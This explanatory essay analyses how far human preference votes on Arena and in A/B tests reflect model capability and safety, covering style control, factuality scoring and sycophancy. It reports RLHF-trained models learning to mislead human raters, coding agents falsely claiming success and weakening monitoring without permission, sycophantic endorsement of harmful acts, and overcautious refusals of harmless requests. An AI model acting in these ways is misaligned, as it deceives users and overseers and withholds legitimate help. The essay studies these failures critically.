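The 59% preference for the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the flagship Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a 63-point lead on Arena's scale. This may look like another case in which preference does not follow capability.

However, Sonnet 4.6 was the newer model, and Anthropic described its benchmark results as approaching those of the Opus models. Users said it was much less prone to "laziness" and to "overengineering", which means building something more complicated than the task needs. They also found it better at following instructions and completing the later steps of a task. Programmers can observe most of these differences in their own work, and several are capabilities in the ordinary sense. A model that solves harder problems on a test may still be worse at doing only what a programmer asked.

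The two Claude Code figures also imply that users preferred Opus 4.5, the flagship, to Sonnet 4.5, the mid-tier model of the same generation. Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time, or odds of 2.33 to 1, and beat Opus 4.5 at odds of 1.44 to 1. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the odds of Opus 4.5 beating Sonnet 4.5 are 2.33 / 1.44 = 1.62 to 1, or about 62%. Arena's voters also ranked Opus 4.5 higher, in 47th place compared with 76th for Sonnet 4.5.

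The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence that preference no longer follows capability, and better evidence that a product's tier is a poor guide to either. Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6 for tasks that need the deepest reasoning, such as reorganising a large codebase, and an average over everyday programming could easily hide an advantage on such work.

### When both answers are good enough

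A stronger model can win few extra votes on requests that both models handle well. Suppose that on a share e of requests the two answers are so close that voters in effect flip a coin, and that the stronger model wins a share w of the rest. Its preference rate is

e/2 + (1 − e)w.

If e is 90% and w is 80%, the stronger model's rate is 45% + 8% = 53%, a lead of 21 points on Arena's scale. Even if it won every difficult request, its rate would be only 55%, a lead of 35 points. A large improvement on difficult requests can therefore produce a gap as small as those at the top of Arena's list.

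Arena lists some models more than once, with different amounts of reasoning, which allows a rough check of whether preference rates follow what a model can do. At a high setting, the model spends longer working through a problem before it answers, which usually helps most with difficult questions. In ITHome's October figures, Opus 4.6 scored 1,504 ± 3 at the high setting and 1,498 ± 3 without it. The six-point gap is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it corresponds to the high setting winning 50.9% of comparisons between the two. Visitors who want a packing list or a polite email have little reason to prefer the version that reasoned for longer.

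Requests that are too hard for both models can also hide a difference between them. If both write a proof that fails, the stronger model may have got further, but a voter who presses "both are bad" gives it no credit. Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected both answers in about a fifth of comparisons in August 2024, so many narrow results may come from two bad answers.

Arena voters separate the leading models much more sharply when they ask for websites than they do in the text ranking. In October, the first and tenth models in the web-development ranking were 139 points apart, so the first would beat the tenth about 69% of the time. The gap in the text ranking was 31 points, an expected win rate of about 54%. Astra was second in web development with 1,786 points. Opus 4.6 was outside the top ten, whose lowest score was 1,674.

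The two rankings contain different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that voters can reward Astra's capability in some conditions. Building a website is harder than answering most chat messages, and voters can check the result by looking at it and trying the buttons. We can't tell from these scores whether the difficulty of the task or the ease of checking it matters more.

### When the rater cannot check the answer

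On difficult questions, a rater may not know which answer is right. The calculation for GPT-4 in the previous section assumed a rater who always knew. Suppose instead that the rater spots the mistake in only a share c of the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong, and votes at random in all other cases. With x and y again the shares of prompts that only the new and only the old model get right, the new model's preference rate is

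1/2 + c(x − y)/2.

Suppose only the new model is right on 30% of prompts and only the old model is right on 10%, so the new model is 20 percentage points more accurate. Suppose also that raters vote at random when they see no difference in correctness. A rater who catches every mistake will prefer the new model 60% of the time, and one who catches a quarter of them will prefer it 52.5% of the time. If wrong answers tend to look better than right ones, raters who miss a mistake will tend to favor the wrong answer, and the more accurate model could lose.

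Training can make this problem worse. Wen and colleagues tested that possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a program predicts they will approve of. The model can earn a higher reward by being right more often or by getting better at sounding right.

The researchers compared models before and after this training on two tasks with known solutions: QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, then checked those judgments against the known solutions.

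After the training, the models convinced more people but did not solve the tasks more accurately. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. Rewarding the models for approval made their errors harder to catch, even though the developers had not asked them to deceive anyone.

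This experiment is two years old, so its figures should not be read as error rates for current models. Its participants also judged whether one answer was correct, whereas raters in a preference test choose the better of two. Seeing a second answer may help raters notice a disagreement, although it won't show them which answer is right. On the other hand, Wen and colleagues' participants were trying to find errors and had several minutes to do it, while Arena's visitors can vote as soon as they have read the answers and are not asked to check them.

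### Arena's factuality score

In 2026 Arena began to check facts itself. When it announced its factuality score, it acknowledged that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect whether an answer is true. The score combines votes with automated fact-checking and is available for the text ranking and for a separate ranking of models that search the web.

Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and breaks each answer into individual claims. It keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and can be checked online. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

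The next step turns these probabilities into something like a vote. If pA and pB are the average probabilities for the claims in answers A and B, the factuality result for A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(pA − pB)/T)).

Equal averages give 0.5, which is a tie. A larger gap moves the result closer to 0 or 1, and the constant T controls how quickly. Arena chose T so that the factuality results vary about as much as the human votes do.

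An answer with no checkable claims never loses on factuality. It ties with an answer whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. When neither answer contains a checkable claim, Arena uses only the human vote. These rules favour an answer of "I don't know" over one with an invented date, but they also protect an answer that avoids saying anything useful.

The human votes are there to correct for that. Arena searches for one set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits both kinds of result as well as possible, minimising

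(1 − w) × (misfit to votes) + w × (misfit to fact checks),

apart from a small technical term that keeps the scores stable. The weight w is 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why it is not 100%. One answer might contain a lot of helpful information of which 90% is true, and another might contain very little, all of it true. Arena argues that most people would want the second only when the stakes were extremely high.

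By the time of the announcement, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. It found that 87% were true and that models made about five checkable claims per answer. If false claims were spread evenly and independently, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one, since 1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50. The real share is probably lower because false claims probably cluster in particular answers, and Arena calls its fact-checking "very pedantic". Even so, a voter who checked the claims would often find something wrong.

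Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality across models. Most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level. Arena concluded that people generally preferred Anthropic's models but that OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual. That conclusion fits the October results, in which OpenAI had no model in the text top ten, though Arena reached it before Astra existed.

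Arena found that preference scores had risen over time for nearly every developer, but that only OpenAI had also steadily improved factuality. Google's most factual models were still those in the older Gemini 2.5 series. Anthropic's most factual Opus model was version 4.5 until 4.8 appeared. Opus 4.6 was therefore less factual than the model it replaced, yet it ranks 40 places higher in voter preference.

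The correlation could be weak even if voters notice errors. They may see a wrong date and still prefer the answer for its other qualities. The two answers may also be equally accurate, so voters have to choose on other grounds. An evaluator could test these explanations by showing voters the fact-check after they have chosen and letting them choose again. Voters would often switch if they had missed the error, but not if they had seen it and didn't mind.

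Factuality is also only one part of capability. The score does not cover whether a program runs, an argument is valid or a plan would work. It also misses a model's false statements about its own actions, such as claiming to have run tests that it never ran, because nobody can verify them on the web. Visitors see the ranking based on votes alone unless they switch the score on.

### Useful answers and correct answers

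A defender of preference rates can reply that people don't use language models to pass exams. If Opus 4.6 is as popular with voters as a model that scores ten points higher on an index, the index may measure things they don't need. Gutierrez and colleagues cite evidence that scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with how well models performed in clinical work. A disagreement between Arena and Epoch therefore doesn't by itself show which measure leaves something out.

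*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) provides experimental evidence for this reply. It studied people using four models, three of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for social conversation, question answering, crosswords, text summarisation and metaphor writing. In 1,015 recorded sessions, models that did better in tests without a user did not always do better with one. In some cases, the model that did worst in those tests did as well as the others, or better, when a person worked with it.

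Lee and colleagues separated quality, such as accuracy and fluency, from preference, which covers a person's attitude, including enjoyment and satisfaction. A reader can admire a story but dislike its genre. They also distinguished the user's view from an outsider's, and the final text from the process of producing it. For the crosswords, they measured how many answers were correct, how helpful users found the model and how much they enjoyed using it. Someone might enjoy a crossword more with a model that gives good hints than with one that fills in the grid.

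An Arena vote combines all of this into one choice, so it doesn't show whether the voter was rewarding accuracy, ease of reading or a pleasant conversation. This hardly matters for a bedtime story or a birthday message, because the person who asked for it is the best judge of whether it worked.

The defence is much weaker when usefulness depends on something the voter can't see. Suppose someone asks how two medicines interact and prefers a clear but wrong answer to a hesitant but correct one. The clear answer was more satisfying to read but less useful, and the person may find that out only after taking the medicines.

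## How far do length, formatting and confidence sway the vote?

A rater who can't tell which of two answers about medicines is right can still see which is longer, which has headings and which sounds confident. Of these features, length has the strongest measured link with votes. Headings and lists matter much less when the answers are of similar length. Confident wording makes raters overlook mistakes.

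Raters rely on such features partly because checking takes time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers 60 pence to check a pair of answers for a list of errors, and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes per pair. Workers who gave only an overall score earned 30 pence a pair, which implies they spent less than a minute and a half on each.

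### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving five language models hidden instructions, including one to answer authoritatively and persuasively and another to be cautious and uncertain. The models wrote 1,500 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

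| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd workers reported more.

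The researchers knew what they were testing. They also sampled only about 60 answers for each instruction, so their percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether sounding assertive raised the marks or whether better answers sounded more assertive. Raters marked each answer on its own, out of five, so the marks don't show how many votes a confident tone would win in a direct comparison.

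The models in that experiment date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different now. Wu and Aji later found some support for the general finding in *Style Over Substance*. They asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias in how these judges rated factual errors.

Tone matters on Arena too, although the available figures are for cheerfulness rather than confidence. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones. "Very positive" answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time. LMArena's example of a very positive answer uses emoji and more than 200 words to name the actor who owned a particular Doberman. However, "very negative" answers beat "negative" ones 64.8% of the time, so the more cheerful answer did not always win.

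### Longer answers and neater ones

Scale AI runs a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare two answers without showing which models wrote them. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If it makes no difference which answer is on the left, 13% of votes were ties and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

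In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters' quality scores rose with answer length only until the answers became repetitive.

Scale AI found that users also liked richer formatting. Most chatbots format answers with Markdown, symbols that a website converts into headings, bullet points and bold text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes answered in plain text instead, and both ranked low. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth among 13 models.

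Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledged that some other difference between the answers could explain the preference. For example, a model that reasons for longer may respond more slowly and also write a better answer.

### How style control works

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates model scores with answer length and formatting held equal. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it in August 2024 and described the method in *Does style matter?* (2024).

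The ordinary Bradley–Terry model uses only the two models' scores. In terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, it is

log-odds that A beats B = a − b.

For each comparison, style control also measures how far the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It calculates each difference in proportion to the total:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

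Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their proportional difference is 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these figures to put the four features on a comparable scale, and adds them to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + g₁ × length difference + g₂ × heading difference + g₃ × list difference + g₄ × bold difference.

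A computer finds the model scores and the four coefficients, g₁ to g₄, that together best fit all the votes. It can separate the effect of length from model quality because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. If there were only two models and the length difference between their answers never changed, no calculation could separate the two effects.

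In the 2024 fit, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, one unit is a typical difference in length between two answers. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer has odds of winning of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, so it wins 56.2% of the time. An answer with one unit more of lists wins 50.8% of the time.

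Without the adjustment for length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Most of the apparent benefit of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them. LMArena's 2025 analysis of newer votes found nearly the same coefficient for length, 0.238.

### What happened to the rankings in 2024

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, examined some of the model's wins and noted its distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks. The post also noted that Claude refused too many requests, a problem that style control does not correct. The table shows how the adjustment changed LMSYS's ranking for all prompts and for a set of harder ones.

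| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two models in the table that fell were small versions of larger ones. Perhaps developers find it easier to teach a small model to write like a strong one than to teach it to solve the same problems. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a preview version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro also fell, from 11th to 18th on all prompts.

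Style control now appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. In August 2025, Arena announced that its search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there, which implies that other rankings defaulted to the adjusted version. Arena was still publishing style-controlled text scores in 2026, when andreferretti, a user of its public data, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the website's top ten was missing from them.

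If the main text scores are adjusted for length and formatting, they imply win rates for answers that are similar in both, and a model's actual share of the votes could be higher or lower. The adjustment would also make wordiness an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 4.6 scoring higher than GPT-6 Astra, though Opus could still benefit from its tone, which the 2024 adjustment does not cover.

### A 60% preference with length held equal

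Suppose raters prefer a new model to an old one in 60% of decisive votes, and the new model's answers are typically one unit longer. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and the log-odds are 0.405. Using the 2024 coefficient and ignoring formatting, length accounts for 0.249 of this:

0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156.

The adjustment cuts the new model's lead on Arena's scale from 70 points to 27. The remaining log-odds of 0.156 are odds of 1.17 to 1, or a preference rate of 53.9%. If the new model's answers were 1.6 units longer, the adjustment would remove the lead.

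The lower rate is an estimate of how people would vote if the two models wrote answers of equal length, not a count of actual votes. It assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model and every request, but a longer answer may help someone planning a wedding and annoy someone who wants to know the time in Tokyo.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed that a model tuned for voters could differ from the one people received. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, advertised an "experimental chat version" that scored 1,417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, Tech Edition (2025) reported, but it wasn't the model Meta had made available for download. Meta's website described the Arena version as "optimised for conversationality".

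After complaints, LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The downloadable version tied for last among 13 models in a September 2025 ranking based on Scale AI users' preferences, and was 260th in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026.

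In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said it was changing its rules to prevent similar confusion. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with different versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". However, Meta had not said that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. The case also drew attention to private testing of many versions, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises.

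The experimental version of Meta's Maverick fell in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emoji together, so style probably explains part of its success. Emoji seem to have contributed little, because their coefficient across all models was close to zero (−0.004). We can't attribute the whole gap between the two Mavericks to style, since Meta may have changed other things when it tuned one of them for conversation.

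### Is good presentation part of quality?

Someone repairing a bicycle has good reason to prefer numbered steps to a solid paragraph, even if both contain the same instructions. Removing the effect of presentation from a score may therefore seem wrong. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff may well find the unadjusted preference rate more useful, because the staff will read the answers as the model writes them.

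The adjusted score is more useful to a developer who can change the presentation. Hosking and colleagues altered the tone of their models' answers with a one-sentence instruction, and a developer can often ask for headings or shorter answers just as easily. If people prefer a new model mainly for its layout, a better instruction to the old model might achieve much the same result, but it is much less likely to make the old model solve a problem it could not solve before.

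Confidence is harder to defend as part of quality, because it helps the reader only if the model sounds more certain when it is more likely to be right. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers asked for an assertive tone whether or not the model was likely to be right, and crowd workers then missed most of the errors.

### Useful detail or padding

Style control doesn't separate extra words that improve an answer from those that don't. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where a model that explains its steps will write more and may also be more likely to reach the right answer. Voters might choose that answer because it is correct, but the regression would attribute part of their preference to length.

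In the 60% example, the new model may have repeated itself, and voters may have mistaken the extra text for thoroughness. Or it may have included a necessary warning that the old model left out. The votes and word counts could be identical in both cases, so style control would reduce the preference to 53.9% either way. That reduction would be reasonable if the model had repeated itself, but it would penalise the model for including the warning.

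A single length coefficient also averages the effects of padding and useful detail. Suppose half of the extra length in the data is padding and raises the log-odds by 0.10 per unit, while the other half is useful detail and raises them by 0.40. The regression would estimate a coefficient of about 0.25, or 43 points on Arena's scale. The adjustment would subtract those 43 points both from a model that gained 17 points by adding one unit of padding and from a model that gained 69 by adding one unit of useful detail, which voters had good reason to prefer.

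More votes of the same kind would make the coefficient more precise but would not resolve this problem. To resolve it, researchers could make two longer versions of one model's answer, one that adds repetition and one that adds an equal amount of relevant information, then randomly assign raters to compare one of them with the original. If both versions won equally often, raters would be responding to length itself, whereas if only the informative version gained votes, they would be responding to the added information.

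## Can preference rates show whether a model is safe?

A high preference rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. Evaluators often remove risky prompts from the test, and serious but rare failures barely change an average. An unsafe answer may also hurt someone other than the rater. Raters sometimes prefer the unsafe answer, so a developer who trains or selects models on their votes can make a model less safe. Raters can provide useful evidence about harm, but mostly when evaluators ask them about it directly.

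### The prompts OpenAI left out

In the 2023 test of GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, OpenAI removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content before labellers saw any answers. Suppose one model would explain how to build a bomb and the other would refuse. If the test includes no prompts about bombs, this difference can't affect the result, however many answers the labellers compare.

Such a filter spares labellers from reading abusive material. It also removes requests, such as those for help building a bomb, for which "Which answer would the user have wanted?" is the wrong question to ask labellers. OpenAI tested GPT-4's handling of such requests separately. According to its technical report, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The 70.2% preference rate is not evidence for or against that claim.

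Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) write in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that researchers commonly test safety on high-risk prompts and usefulness on separate, harmless ones, which rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms. A preference test on everyday prompts can therefore miss excessive caution as well as danger. For example, it may not include a request like "How do I kill a Python process?", which an overcautious model might refuse because of the word "kill".

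Leaving the risky prompts in would help only a little. Suppose they make up 1% of a test between two otherwise equal models, and raters always vote against a model that complies with them. A model that complied every time would still win 49.5% of comparisons.

### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. If the prompts are independent, the chance that this never happens in 5,214 comparisons, the size of OpenAI's test, is

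(1 − 1/10,000)^5,214 = 0.59.

The labellers would therefore have a 59% chance of never seeing the problem. An evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the dangerous answer appeared once and lost the model a vote it would otherwise have won, the preference rate would fall by 1/5,214, or 0.02 percentage points. The margin of error on OpenAI's result was about 60 times as large. Yet a failure rate of one per 10,000 would matter a great deal in a popular product. Across Arena's 60 million monthly conversations, that would be 6,000 failures a month.

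Even a failure ten times as common would be hard to detect from votes. If two models were equal except that one gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000 and always lost when it did, that model's preference rate would be 49.95%, a deficit of about 0.3 points on Arena's scale. Shrinking the margin of error to the size of that deficit would take about 3.8 million comparisons between the two models, equal to about two fifths of all the votes in Arena's text ranking.

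The problem is partly one of weighting. A rater casts one vote whether the losing answer contains a clumsy sentence or a lethal dose.

Evaluators can learn much more from a similar number of cases if they look for failures directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real transcripts from coding agents, which are models that write and run programs for a user. The researchers looked for agents that made misleading claims of success or weakened monitoring without permission. In SWE-chat, a public collection of such sessions, they found severe cases of misleading claims in 1.8% of sessions and of weakened monitoring in 1.9%.

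A preference test could easily miss a problem of that size. If a model overstated what it had done in 1.8% of comparisons and lost all of those comparisons, its preference rate against an otherwise equal rival would fall from 50% to 49.1%. That fall is smaller than the margin of error for 5,214 comparisons, which is 1.4 points. In practice the fall would probably be even smaller, because a user who believes the work is finished has no reason to vote against the model that said so.

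Even if experts had checked every answer to the 5,214 prompts in OpenAI's test and found nothing dangerous, they could not have ruled out a failure rate somewhat below one in 1,740. A model that fails on average once in 1,740 prompts has a 5% chance of getting through 5,214 without a failure.

### When someone else bears the harm

A visitor who asks for a convincing fake email from a bank may rate the response highly, but the people who receive the email don't get to rate it. The same problem arises with ordinary requests, especially when someone asks for advice about a quarrel and gives the model only one side.

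*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The study measured how often the models took the user's side.

The researchers prompted the models with 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. On another set of 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, including deception and illegal acts, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. In one statement, the writer considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

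The writer might prefer a model that approves of the forgery, while the supervisor would presumably object. A preference test in which only the writer votes would then record a vote for the approving model. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that a sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider their point of view. The user may therefore get no reminder that the answer affects someone else.

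Reddit readers can also misjudge a dispute. Like the models, they hear only one side, and the researchers acknowledged that the human answers they used for comparison probably reflected American norms. Some of the models' disagreements with the forum may have been reasonable, but we can't use the user's preference to identify which ones, because the user is a party to the dispute.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

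In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that users in a trial had liked. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

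OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes that the thumbs-up data and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI did not say how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data, so we can't use the episode to isolate the effect of training on user approval.

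Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave a small number of users the new version in an A/B test. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The A/B results suggested that people liked the update, but OpenAI did not publish a preference rate or the number of users.

OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before release, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Several said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process also had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

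The numbers conflicted with the testers' impressions, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used approval to help decide whether the training had worked. If people reward agreement, such training will produce a more agreeable model, and that model will do better in the test. A larger test would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without exposing this problem.

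The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

Users' reactions also helped OpenAI discover the mistake, because the company was monitoring feedback along with early usage and internal signals. Approval from a small trial and complaints after a wide release are both user feedback, but people who complain in words can describe what is wrong, which they can't do by voting for the other answer.

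OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said problems such as deception, hallucination (stating invented things as fact), unreliability and unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when A/B tests of user preference looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests and promised to give more weight to expert testers. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

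### Experiments with flattering advice

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the update changed how users treated other people. Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of effect in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum. They did not know that the forum's readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read an answer that either supported them or agreed with those readers. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

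Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how average ratings changed with sycophantic answers, relative to the other answers.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
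| Imagined dispute, with the answer credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, discussed live | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People still rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, by an average of 9% in the first and third experiments, which Cheng and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of the article. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. An evaluator who looked only at these ratings would have picked the model that left people less willing to apologise.

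The 9% doesn't translate into a preference rate of 59%. Each participant saw only one kind of answer and rated it on a seven-point scale, so the experiments don't show how people would vote if they saw both. Seeing the critical answer beside the flattering one might make some people notice the flattery or make it more attractive.

The researchers also measured harm indirectly, by asking what people were willing to do rather than whether they later apologised. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who came away feeling more justified may have been right. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that sycophancy distorts judgment, because readers had agreed on who was at fault, but the participants had no personal stake in them.

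The content of the advice mattered, but its style does not seem to explain the effect. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Sycophantic answers would therefore probably keep much of their advantage in Arena's scores even with style control.

### Refusals lose votes

A model that refuses a dangerous request may be doing what its developer intended, but the user gets nothing they can use. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch examined how Arena's voters respond to refusals. He separated ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request seems wrong or harmful, from technical ones, in which it says it lacks an ability or some information.

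Ethical refusals won less often than either technical refusals or ordinary answers. Voters may accept that a chatbot can't open a file but resent one that implies they have bad intentions. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one for illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. So voters take some account of whether a refusal makes sense, but a model still loses votes by refusing.

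People can also dislike refusals that protect them from false information. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinated ones and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. Even with explanations, average satisfaction across all the answers remained slightly below that of participants who received no refusals. A model that invents answers could therefore please users more than one that declines to answer.

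A small number of refusals can outweigh a dangerous failure in the score. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses 2% of requests and wins only a tenth of those comparisons. Its preference rate is

0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 10% = 49.2%,

which puts it about six points behind on Arena's scale. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and loses every time, is only about 0.3 points behind an equal rival. The six-point penalty would be the same whether the refusals prevented 2% of users from building weapons or prevented them from getting harmless recipes.

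Safety training can make a model lose comparisons even when it doesn't refuse. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with versions of themselves that had the refusal mechanism removed. They used harmless prompts that sound risky, in English and five other languages, and asked GPT-5-mini to choose the more useful answer. On two of the three prompt sets, the original models usually refused barely more often than the altered ones but still lost comparisons. Their answers tended to be less practical and to cover less.

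Safety training seemed to make Qwen3, one of the four models, only slightly less useful in some languages. A separate test with harmful prompts suggested this was because its safety mechanism often failed to engage in those languages. Someone who looked only at usefulness could have mistaken the small loss for a sign of well-judged safety training. Because the judge in this study was a language model, we can't tell from the results how strongly people would have preferred the altered versions.

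### Asking which answer is more harmful

A defender of human judgment can reply that these raters were answering the wrong question, and that evaluators can instead ask which answer is more harmful. Anthropic asked this in 2022 when collecting human judgments to train a helpful and harmless assistant. For helpfulness, crowd workers talked to a model and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer.

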